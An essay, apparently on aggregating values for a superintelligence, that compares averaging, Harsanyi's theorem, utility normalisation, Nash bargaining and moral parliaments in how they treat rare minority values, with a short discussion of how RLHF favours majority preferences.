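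Everyone gets some resources, because the gain from additional resources grows without limit as a person's share approaches zero. The formula doesn't depend on how many people have the same taste, so a taste unique to one person gets as much per head as one that millions share. But averaging gives less to people whose tastes take more resources to satisfy. Suppose 99 people have ordinary tastes and one person needs ten times the resources to reach the same utility. She gets about 0.1 per cent of the resources and a utility of 0.01, whereas an equal share would have given her a utility of about 0.03. Someone who needed only a tenth of the ordinary amount would get ten times the usual share.

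Diminishing returns protect rare values much less when people share the thing they value, because each unit that goes to A benefits ninety people at once, while a unit in a private share benefits one. If A's supporters had a utility of √*a*, and likewise for B and C, the best shares would be proportional to the squares of the group sizes, or 8,100 to 81 to 1. C would get about 0.012 per cent of the stock, roughly an eightieth of its proportional share. Shares would be exactly proportional to group sizes if utility rose with the logarithm of the resources, since maximising a sum of logarithms is equivalent to maximising the product of utilities, as Nash bargaining does.

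Averaging therefore preserves the values of the diarist and the wearer of green shoes, whose tastes are private and take few resources to satisfy. It usually fails people whose values concern a shared world and who always want more of what they value, unless they are the largest group.

Current training methods for language models can treat minorities similarly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one score to many people's comparisons of answers, then trains a model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that the model that best meets this objective raises each answer's share of support to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty and usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80 per cent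 of people prefer one answer, 20 per cent prefer the other, and β is 0.1, the odds of four to one become about a million to one, and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. The paper also proposes an objective with a separate reward for variety. One setting of this objective matches the split in the population, though a setting between that and standard RLHF worked best in practice. RLHF isn't pure averaging, however. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that the single score describes a "mythical" user, and that optimising for that user can leave real people's average utility far below what was possible.

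### Harsanyi's theorem

If averaging can erase so much, one might simply prefer another rule. The best argument against doing so is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from three premises:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The person can rank any two lotteries without going in circles, and very small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. By the independence axiom, a person who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
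- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Together, these premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. In the version that Karni and Weymark (2024) state in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, the unanimity premise is strong Pareto and every weight is positive.

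By the third premise, if each person's utility is the same for two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good for society, so society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries. By the first premise, each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and by the second, society's utility must be halfway too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant behaves this way.

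Any rule other than the weighted sum therefore has to break one of the premises. Suppose an agent cares only about the worst-off person in the final outcome. It can give two people a utility of 0.4 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both people prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The agent chooses the certain 0.4 against both their preferences, because the toss always leaves one of them with 0.

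*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, uses the theorem to argue against adding a separate concern for equality to a superintelligence's goals. According to the post, equality matters only because people are averse to risk, and their utilities already reflect that. A commenter replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should say which premise they reject. Slightly relaxing the unanimity premise won't help, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of it still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

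The theorem is a strong argument for averaging because its premises require little more than consistency and respect for unanimous wishes. It gives much less reason to expect that rare values will survive, because positive weights ensure only that everyone's preferences are counted. In the running example, C's supporter has a positive weight and still gets nothing.

### Which premise could go?

Critics most often reject the independence axiom for society. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell an example by Peter Diamond in which a government has one indivisible good that two identical people want. If giving it to either person is equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

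Epstein and Segal therefore replace independence with weaker conditions, including a preference for tossing a coin when two options are equally good overall but people disagree about them. They prove that society must then maximise a quadratic function that favours more even utilities. Harsanyi objected that valuing artificial lotteries leads to very odd policies, and Epstein and Segal try to answer him.

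Even if they succeed, C may gain nothing. One simple function of the kind they describe subtracts half the square of each person's utility before adding up the results. In the running example, it gives about 91 per cent of the stock to A, 9 per cent to B and none to C, so a concern for fairness can help a minority of nine but still leave out a minority of one. At that split, giving slightly more stock to either A or B raises society's total at a rate of about 8.2 per unit, while the first unit for C adds only 1.

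Bargaining also challenges the same premise. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines two agents, one that wants at least 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants as much turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off than fighting has to prefer a fifty-fifty lottery to the certain victory of either side, but a weighted sum never ranks a lottery above both of its possible results. Another participant suggests tossing the coin first and then building a consistent agent for the winner. The first commenter objects that this agent wouldn't embody the two sides' joint preferences. C's supporter might still accept such a lottery, since it would give her a one per cent chance of the whole stock, which is her proportional share and which averaging never offers.

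The unanimity premise is also less convincing when people disagree about probabilities. Two rivals might both favour a duel because each expects to win, but their agreement is a poor reason to go ahead. This objection is weaker against collective extrapolation, since people who knew everything the superintelligence knew would presumably share its probability estimates.

The theorem also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. An agent that averaged whatever preferences people had at the time would have a reason to get rid of rare values, not just ignore them. In the running example, it could raise the total from 90 to 91 by turning C's supporter into a supporter of A. The LessWrong post avoids this problem by using only the current preferences of people alive now.

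Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept that Harsanyi proved society maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but argue that he didn't prove this sum measures people's total well-being. The utilities describe people's choices between lotteries, and other sets of numbers would put the same lotteries in the same order. The axioms don't imply that a gain of 0.2 is as large a benefit for one person as for another.

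### A common scale

The theorem also doesn't determine the sizes of the weights. Even "equal weights" means nothing without a common scale, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 changes none of their preferences. But if we do this to the utilities of C's supporter, the total becomes 90*a* + 9*b* + 100*c*, and the whole stock goes to C.

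*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a separate argument Harsanyi made for equal weights. He argued that an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, and would therefore maximise average utility. In the running example, such a person has a 90 per cent chance of being a supporter of A and would give A everything. But comparing life in one person's place with life in another's already requires a common scale.

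The simplest scale, usually called range normalisation, gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, as in the running example. Dhillon and Mertens showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that adding up utilities on this scale is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, a proof that no satisfactory way of combining rankings exists. Their main change was to let the strength of people's preferences count. Range normalisation also limits the "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a plain sum would give it everything. Karni and Weymark defend the scale as a moral judgement that people should be treated as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

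The scale for each person's preferences depends on which options count as best and worst. Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss a choice involving five children in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. One option gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If only these two options set the scale, each child's preference has a strength of 1, and the extra toys win by four to one. If the scale also includes possible options in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy counts for almost nothing, and the cure wins.

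The wider scale is safer for rare values because it distinguishes a small group's desperate need from a large group's mild preference. It is also better for consistency, since Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that rescaling for each new set of options can produce circular choices across decisions. But the wider scale is harder to use, because someone has to decide which possible futures to include beyond the options actually available.

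### One intense wish

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly discuss how one person should weigh competing moral theories, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They want each party to have an "equal say". They think range normalisation, which scales every party's values from 0 to 1, fails to provide this because it depends only on the two extremes. In their example, Sophie gives 1 per cent credence to a theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. After scaling, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Range normalisation therefore forbids Sophie from lying to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

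A campaigner who wants green shoes banned and cares about nothing else would have the same advantage. The shoes make a tiny difference on each wearer's scale, which runs from torture to bliss, while the ban makes the difference between the bottom and the top of the campaigner's scale. If the shoes are worth 0.001 to each wearer and the ban is worth 1 to her, the ban wins unless there are more than a thousand wearers.

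Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread across all the options. It does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far those utilities typically lie from their average.

Suppose there are a hundred equally likely options. A woman cares only about whether one particular option happens, while a man likes fifty of them and dislikes the other fifty. Under range normalisation, her wish and his preference each have a strength of 1. The standard deviation of her utilities is about 0.1 and that of his is 0.5, so under variance normalisation her wish has a strength of about 10 and his preference a strength of 2. If her wish concerned one option in a million, its strength would be about 1,000. Variance normalisation concentrates her influence on whether that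 option happens, leaving her none over the choice among the others.

The two methods also treat a person's mild preferences differently. Suppose the woman also likes about half of the other options, each a tenth as much as her great wish. Under range normalisation, the wish takes up most of her scale, so her mild preferences are a tenth as strong as the man's preferences. Under variance normalisation, they are nearly half as strong.

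Variance normalisation therefore gives more weight to narrow, intense wishes, but the effect depends on which options are counted and how likely each is. If the options are to give everything to A, to B or to C, and all three are equally likely, everyone's utilities are equally spread out and A wins as before. If each option's probability instead matches its share of supporters, with C at one per cent, C's supporter counts for about three times as much as a supporter of A. A's ninety supporters still outweigh her by about thirty to one, and C gets nothing. Neither method removes the incentive to exaggerate, since, according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no Pareto-efficient way of setting the scale is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator.

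The choice of utility scale can matter more to the would-be sculptor of stars than the number of stars. Suppose the other 99 people each care only about their own stars, with utility that grows as the square root of the number they get, while the sculptor gains equally from every star. If everyone's utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole universe, she gets no stars, however large the universe is. Even when the others have divided everything among themselves, a little more is worth about five times as much to each of them as to her. But if each star adds the same amount to her utility regardless of the universe's size, then in a large enough universe the others eventually have so many stars that one more is worth less to them than to her, and all the remaining stars go into the sculpture.

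## Does Nash bargaining protect rare values?

Averaging depends heavily on the scale used to compare people's satisfaction, but Nash bargaining needs no common scale. It treats combining people's values as making a deal that everyone could accept, and chooses the deal with the largest product of people's gains instead of the largest sum.

The mathematician John Nash worked the rule out for two people. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines two highly rational people who bargain equally well, know each other's tastes, and could both gain by cooperating in any of several ways. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if bargaining fails. A person's gain from a deal is the utility it gives them minus their utility at the disagreement point. With *n* people, the rule chooses the outcome that maximises

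(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)…(*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

where *d*₁ is the first person's utility at the disagreement point. Only outcomes that leave nobody below that point are eligible, and lotteries between outcomes count as outcomes too.

In Nash's example, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gives each object a utility for each man and finds that Bill should trade everything but the box for everything Jack owns but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. With the same utilities, the largest possible sum of gains is 18. One trade that reaches it gives Bill everything Jack owns in exchange for the book, which leaves Jack 2 worse off than with no trade.

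### Four axioms and a short proof

Nash derives the product from conditions that he thinks a reasonable bargain should meet. In the usual modern list there are four:

- Efficiency: the solution is never an outcome that both people would gladly swap for another available one.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of scale: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility makes no difference to the outcome chosen.
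- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution is still available, and the disagreement point stays put, it remains the solution.

To prove this, we set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point and rescale them so that the available outcome with the largest product gives each person exactly 1. No available outcome can now give a total above 2. If one did, a lottery that usually picked (1, 1) and occasionally picked that outcome would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one edge along the line where utilities add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution. Shrinking the square back to the real options doesn't remove (1, 1), so by the last axiom it is still the solution.

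That last axiom is the disputed one. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses a different set of four axioms and gets a different unique solution for two people, in which each gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose a woman and a man divide a cake, but she has no use for more than half. Nash's rule gives them half each, just as if both had wanted the whole cake. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her a third and him two thirds, because each then has two thirds of their maximum. The diarist, who wants only a little paper, has reason to prefer Nash's axiom.

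### Why nobody is left with nothing

As one person's gain approaches zero, so does the product of everyone's gains, however large the other gains are, whereas the sum loses only that person's contribution.

Suppose the stock in the running example stays idle if the hundred people fail to agree, so everyone's disagreement utility is 0. The rule then maximises *a*⁹⁰*b*⁹*c*, or equivalently its logarithm, 90 ln *a* + 9 ln *b* + ln *c*. Giving a little more stock to A raises the logarithm at a rate of 90/*a*, compared with 9/*b* for B and 1/*c* for C. These rates are equal at the best division, so A gets 90 per cent of the stock, B gets 9 and C gets 1. C's share is proportional to its support, which it wasn't under strict intersection or averaging.

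The result doesn't depend on how people are grouped into factions, so a group gains nothing by splitting or merging. Ninety people with the same utility contribute the same factor whether they are counted as one bloc or as two blocs of 45.

Maximizing the product also guarantees everyone a minimum gain. Let *g* be a person's gain in the chosen outcome and *v* their gain in some other eligible outcome. Moving a tiny probability ε from the chosen outcome to the other multiplies that person's gain by 1 + ε(*v*/*g* − 1). Across all *n* people, it multiplies the product by roughly 1 + ε(*S* − *n*), where *S* is the sum of everyone's *v*/*g*. The chosen outcome already has the largest product, so *S* can't be more than *n*, and neither can any one person's *v*/*g*. Everyone therefore gets at least 1/*n* of the most they could gain from any eligible outcome. C's supporter gets exactly her minimum,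 0.01.

This guarantee has a gap because Nash considers only cases in which both people could gain. Suppose the disagreement point is today's world, in which people wear green shoes, and the campaigner cares only about a ban. She can gain only if the wearers lose, so every eligible outcome gives her a gain of zero. The product is then zero whatever happens to everyone else, so the rule scores a wonderful future the same as a mediocre one. Leaving out anyone who can't gain would fix this, but her value would then have no effect.

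### What a compromise is worth

The hybrid use improves matters greatly for C's supporter. If a fraction *h* of the stock goes to the hybrid and the rest goes to A, each supporter of A has a utility of 1 − 0.2*h* and everyone else has 0.8*h*. With an idle stock as the disagreement point, the product is

(1 − 0.2*h*)⁹⁰(0.8*h*)¹⁰.

As *h* rises, the utility of A's supporters falls, which lowers the logarithm at a rate of 18/(1 − 0.2*h*), and the utility of the other ten people rises, which raises it at a rate of 10/*h*. Both rates are 20 when *h* is 0.5, so half the stock goes to A and half to the hybrid. A's supporters then have a utility of 0.9, and the other ten people have 0.4. Giving B or C some stock directly wouldn't help, because at this division a little more stock raises the logarithm at a rate of 100 if it goes to A or the hybrid, but only 22.5 if it goes to B and 2.5 if it goes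 to C.

Averaging left the hybrid unused. A's supporters get 0.9 with or without it, so only the other ten benefit from its use.

C's supporter owes most of her utility of 0.4 to the nine people who support B. If she stopped caring, the hybrid's share would fall only from 50 to about 45 per cent. If she faced 99 supporters of A on her own, the hybrid would get 5 per cent and her utility would be 0.04. C itself gets none of the stock in any of these cases, and her support instead increases the share of a compromise she likes nearly as much.

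### The fallback matters as much as the formula

So far the alternative to a deal has been an idle stock. Suppose instead that people who fail to agree divide the stock in proportion to their numbers, so the disagreement utilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The product becomes

(0.1 − 0.2*h*)⁹⁰(0.8*h* − 0.09)⁹(0.8*h* − 0.01),

and its logarithm is largest when

18/(0.1 − 0.2*h*) = 7.2/(0.8*h* − 0.09) + 0.8/(0.8*h* − 0.01).

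The solution is *h* ≈ 0.149, so about 85 per cent of the stock goes to A and 15 per cent to the hybrid. A's supporters get a utility of about 0.97, and everyone else gets about 0.12. C's supporter gets less than a third of what she got before, even though her fallback rose from 0 to 0.01. The fallback of A's supporters rose far more, from 0 to 0.9, so they now have little to lose if the talks fail.

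A worse fallback can hurt C's supporter even more. Suppose there is no hybrid and a failure to agree would start a war that everyone rates at −1, as far below an idle stock as their favourite use is above it. People's gains are then 1 + *a*, 1 + *b* and 1 + *c*, and the product is largest when A gets the entire stock, as under averaging. C's supporter gains 1 just by avoiding the war, half of the most she could gain, so her factor is well above zero even if C gets nothing. A much milder fallback is enough to eliminate the smaller shares. C's share falls to zero once the fallback is about 0.01 worse than an idle stock, and B's once it is about 0.11 worse.

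The advantage reverses if the disaster would fall mainly on the majority. Suppose 99 people want to wear green shoes and one campaigner wants a ban. If talks broke down, she would be no worse off than if the shoes were allowed, but each wearer would be worse off than under a ban, by more than 99 times what the shoes are worth to them. The rule then imposes the ban with certainty, because each wearer's factor hardly changes when they give up the shoes, while hers rises from zero.

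Somebody therefore has to choose the disagreement point, and for collective extrapolation no choice is obviously right. Nash's simplest case assumes that neither person can affect the other without consent. World-directed values break that assumption, since a person who wears green shoes makes the campaigner worse off without the campaigner's consent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider several candidates for a related problem, including a point at which every party gets its worst available result, random dictatorship, and whatever follows from doing nothing. In the running example, random dictatorship has the same expected utilities as the proportional split.

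If the fallback in Nash bargaining is a world without the superintelligence, people who are already rich and powerful have the best fallbacks and so get the best deals. If the fallback is everyone's worst possible future, it is so bad that the rule behaves much like averaging. Treating people equally at the fallback seems fairer to me than either, but then most of the protection for rare values comes from a decision about equality made before the bargaining began.

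### Strong feelings and expensive tastes

Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 multiplies every possible product by 100, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Under averaging, the same change gave C the whole stock. Nash bargaining therefore takes no account of whether one person's feelings are stronger than another's, or of how many resources it takes to satisfy a taste.

People with expensive tastes do better under Nash bargaining than under averaging. In the earlier example of private shares, averaging gave only about 0.1 per cent of the resources to the one person in a hundred with an expensive taste. Under Nash bargaining, if everyone gets nothing when bargaining fails, she gets 1 per cent like everyone else, because needing more resources only multiplies her utility by a constant, which doesn't change the Nash solution. People who are easy to please do worse. Someone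 who needs only a tenth of the usual resources gets ten times the usual share under averaging, but an equal share under Nash bargaining.

People in desperate need can lose much more. Suppose a single dose of a drug would save one person's life or cure another's headache, and neither gets it unless they agree. Each gains 1 on their own scale by getting the dose and 0 by going without, so under Nash bargaining each has an even chance of getting it. The woman who wants to hear a dead language in her village loses in the same way. Averaging gave her the machinery if she cared about it more than everyone else combined, but that comparison has no meaning under Nash bargaining.

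The shape of a person's utility still matters, because rescaling doesn't change it. The would-be sculptor of stars gains equally from every star, while each of the other 99 people has utility that grows with the square root of their own stars. If the fallback is no stars for anyone, taking logarithms gives each of the others half the sculptor's weight, so she gets about 2 per cent of the stars and each of them gets about 1 per cent. Averaging, with everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, gave her none. Nash bargaining thus gives more to a person who gains equally from every star than to people who gain less from each extra one.

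### Tossing the coin again

Getting these results means giving up consistency over time. Suppose two people disagree about whether an indivisible stock should go to A or to B, and get nothing if they can't agree. Either choice gives one person a utility of 1 and the other 0, so the product of their utilities is 0. A fair coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the rule ranks the toss above both of its possible results. But once the coin has landed, the product is zero again, and the rule favors another toss, which would raise it back to 0.25.

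An agent that applied the rule afresh each time would never stop tossing the coin. Before each toss it would plan to accept whichever result came up, and afterwards it would abandon that plan and toss again. If every toss used up a hundredth of the remaining stock, 69 tosses would use up half of it. The agent would do this even though the rule's ranking of outcomes and lotteries stays the same, because that ranking violates the independence axiom, the premise of Harsanyi's theorem that Nash bargaining gives up.

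C's protection can depend on this toss. If the whole stock in the running example had to go to a single use, the rule would draw A, B or C with chances of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. C's supporter benefits only if the agent abides by the first draw, and even then the future has a 99 per cent chance of containing no C.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that someone who values fair chances has a reason to accept the result of a coin toss rather than toss again. Suppose Bobbie gets a good on heads and Robbie gets it on tails. Tossing a second time after heads would give Robbie an overall chance of three quarters and Bobbie one quarter, which destroys the equality the first toss was meant to create. On their view, a fair chance benefits a person even if they lose, and an agent that cares about this benefit can foresee that it will stick to the result.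 The argument works, but it makes the right choice now depend on which chances people had in the past.

In practice, people often don't stick to the result. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) asked people to divide tickets for a prize between two equally deserving households. One household already held the ten red tickets, and most people gave all ten blue ones to the other. On learning that the winning ticket was blue, most then wanted to divide the blue tickets equally, which raises the first household's overall chance to 75 per cent. About 40 per cent of participants strictly preferred to commit in advance, and about 30 per cent preferred to stay flexible. But those who wanted flexibility were more likely to switch, and many of those who chose to commit may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude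 is a simple rule of dividing whatever is still undecided equally. An agent that learned fairness from such behaviour would probably reopen a lottery that a rare value had won.

One defence of giving up independence uses the example of a married couple. She would rather live in Atlanta and he would rather live in Boston, but he has an 80 per cent chance of a wonderful job in California. Suppose Atlanta is worth 0.6 to her and 0.2 to him, Boston is worth 0.3 and 0.5, and California is worth 0.3 and 1. If they choose only between Atlanta and Boston, Boston has the higher product of their two values, 0.15 to 0.12. But if they plan before knowing whether he will get the job, and would move to California if he does, then Atlanta is the better fallback, by about 0.30 to 0.27, because he already does so well in the likelier case.

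If the job falls through, someone might offer to move them to Boston for a penny, hoping to profit from the reversal. They would refuse, because they still follow the plan they made when California was possible. An agent that sticks to its original plan this way tosses a coin only once and can't be drawn into repeatedly reversing its choices.

Critics reply that the couple are two people keeping a promise, and that living in Boston after breaking a promise is a different outcome from living there without having broken one. An ordinary utility function fits all their choices if the description of each outcome includes whether the job offer came. Another objection is that both might do better with a kind of insurance: if the job falls through, they move to Boston and he compensates her. The defence assumes that nothing he could offer would make up for so large a decision.

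Redescribing the outcomes is an easy way to restore consistency, since almost any behaviour fits some utility function if outcomes can include their own history. Sticking to the plan is more useful for an agent that acts on everyone's behalf, but somebody still has to decide when the plan began. Otherwise, C's supporter could learn that she had already lost a fair draw among possibilities that were ruled out before she was born.

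### Bargaining between moral theories

The most detailed comparison of Nash bargaining with averaging concerns a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat each theory as a party to a bargain and raise its gain to the power of the person's confidence in it. They compare this with maximising expected value, which weights each theory's verdict by the same confidence and adds them up.

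One advantage of Nash bargaining is that it needs no common unit for the values of different theories. It is also somewhat less prone to being dominated by a theory with a tiny probability and enormous stakes, though a lopsided disagreement point can still produce that result. Bargaining also favours options that are nearly ideal under every theory. In one example, two theories each assign a value of 1 to their own best option, 0 to the other theory's best option and 0.7 to a third option. Bargaining chooses the third option whenever the person's confidence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent.

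The main weakness of Nash bargaining is that its answer depends on how one divides up decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is equally confident in two moral theories. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. The choice about money matters much more under the utilitarian theory, while the choice about killing matters much more under the common-sense theory. If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. On the values assigned in the example, which run from −10 to 10, this has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under both.

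The scope of the bargain matters a great deal to holders of rare values. Someone who cares intensely about one question and mildly about a thousand others can give way on the thousand to get the one, but only if the bargain covers them all. Likewise, the person dying without the drug could offer the person with the headache something else in exchange. A superintelligence might be able to bargain over the whole future at once, but any simpler system would have to split it into separate decisions, and how it was split could decide who loses.

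Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to the way bargaining handles compromise. Suppose James wants to divide a donation between poverty relief and animal welfare because he is unsure how to compare them. Bargaining can recommend a split even when the value of each cause rises linearly with spending, but it then rates a weighted lottery that sends the whole sum to one cause just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would accept the lottery instead. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, take the appeal of proportional splitting more seriously and point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

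In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected value. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

Their case against bargaining is weaker when the parties are people. Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, as they acknowledge, and no fact settles what would happen if two theories failed to agree. When people fail to agree, there is a real outcome, though it may be too unjust to serve as a baseline. More importantly, a false moral theory has no claim to a share of anything, so resources spent on it may be wasted. C's supporter is a person who has to live with the result, not a one per cent chance that C is right, and leaving her with nothing may wrong her even if it produces the largest total.

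### Do people prefer the product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum and the product with the judgments of adults in the United States. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten waits for appointments, shorten journeys to them, lengthen lives or lower the cost of a visit.

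In one scenario, three proposals would lower the cost of a visit for three groups. The first saves one group 51 dollars and the other two 1 dollar each. The second saves the first group 1 dollar and the other two 101 dollars each. The third saves every group 51 dollars. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, 203 against 153 for the third, but the third has the largest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

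The main set of scenarios used only benefits of 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 such scenarios, and Moore and colleagues drew their test cases from these. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum, while random guessing would have given each about 72. Some participants also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. This should have favored choices that matched the sum, but 165 responses matched the product and 26 matched the sum. With a three-dimensional chart that represented the product as a volume, 145 matched the product and 38 matched the sum.

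The results with charts are more reliable. In control scenarios where both rules gave the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it when participants had no chart, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. With the bar chart, 97 did. Participants also favoured the product over a rule based only on the worst-off group, and over a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty strength where the sum and the product gave different proposals. GPT-4 was the best of the language models tested. Its answers favoured the product even more strongly than people's did when the rules gave different proposals, but it often failed to pick the right proposal when both rules gave the same one.

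The choice between the rules seldom matters in existing data. Moore and colleagues found that the rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas and in 89 of 12,600 cases from a study of how self-driving cars should behave in accidents.

Participants were asked for the best compromise rather than the best proposal, which may have nudged them towards the product. The equal groups matter more for rare values, because the people neglected by the sum in these scenarios made up a third or more of the population. When the minority is one person, the product often favours the majority's proposal too. Suppose one proposal gives 99 people a benefit of 101 each and the last person 1, while another gives all hundred people 51. The first proposal's product is more than 10²⁷ times larger, and the equal proposal would win only if the last person's benefit under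 the first were almost exactly zero. The lone dissenter does much better when the agent can divide resources or hold a lottery than when it has to choose between fixed proposals.

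## How much can one delegate win in a moral parliament?

In a moral parliament, a lone dissenter's delegate can bargain even when every choice is between fixed proposals. The delegate votes on every question, and can vote with others on most of them in return for their support on the one the dissenter cares about.

Philosophers first proposed such a parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) sketches the idea, which Bostrom worked out with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows the result. Bostrom's example is someone who gives a 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much happiness as possible. This person would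 live selfishly but give part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to secure that donation.

Ninety egoists could outvote ten utilitarians, so Bostrom and Ord have the delegates behave as if chance will decide, with each option's probability of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives the egoists a reason to bargain. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, though the delegates don't know this, so no decision is actually made by lottery.

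Arbital later applied the model to CEV, with delegates who stand for people instead of theories.

### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord (2021) describe the procedure in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each then votes for one option, expecting the winner to be drawn at random, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call such a draw proportional chances voting. Like Bostrom, they would actually choose the option with the most votes, so that an option almost everyone rejects can't win by luck.

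If the delegates make no deals, the draw they expect is the same as random dictatorship. Allan Gibbard showed that nobody gains by lying about their favourite under that rule. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictatorship" because, after bargaining, the ballot drawn may be for a compromise rather than for anyone's favourite.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare and prefer the pie, 30 who also count pigs but not clams and prefer the linguine, 10 who count all animals and want the curry, and 20 who object only to pork. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 like the curry least and the 30 prefer the linguine, so neither group has a reason to vote for the curry unless they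 get something in return, such as votes on tomorrow's dinner.

In the running example, the hundred delegates would expect a random draw to award the whole stock. That draw is worth 0.9 to A's supporters, 0.09 to B's and 0.01 to C's, the same as a proportional split. Any other division would leave somebody worse off than the draw, so the delegates gain nothing by making a deal. If they all vote for their favourites, A wins the real count and gets everything. C gets its one per cent only if the delegates happen to settle on the proportional split, which even a slight dislike of risk would make them prefer. Counting the votes instead of holding the draw spares everyone a gamble, but it also removes C's one per cent chance of winning the whole stock.

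The hybrid use lets the delegates agree, because they would all rather put between about 11 and 50 per cent of the stock into it, and the rest into A, than accept the draw. C's supporter would get a utility between 0.09 and 0.4, depending on the share the delegates chose.

Compromises of this kind matter most when people's projects undo each other. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gives half her savings to a fertility initiative and half to a contraception initiative, the effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria have some value under both theories, so two delegates who could talk to each other might agree to fund those instead.

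### Keeping delegates to their word

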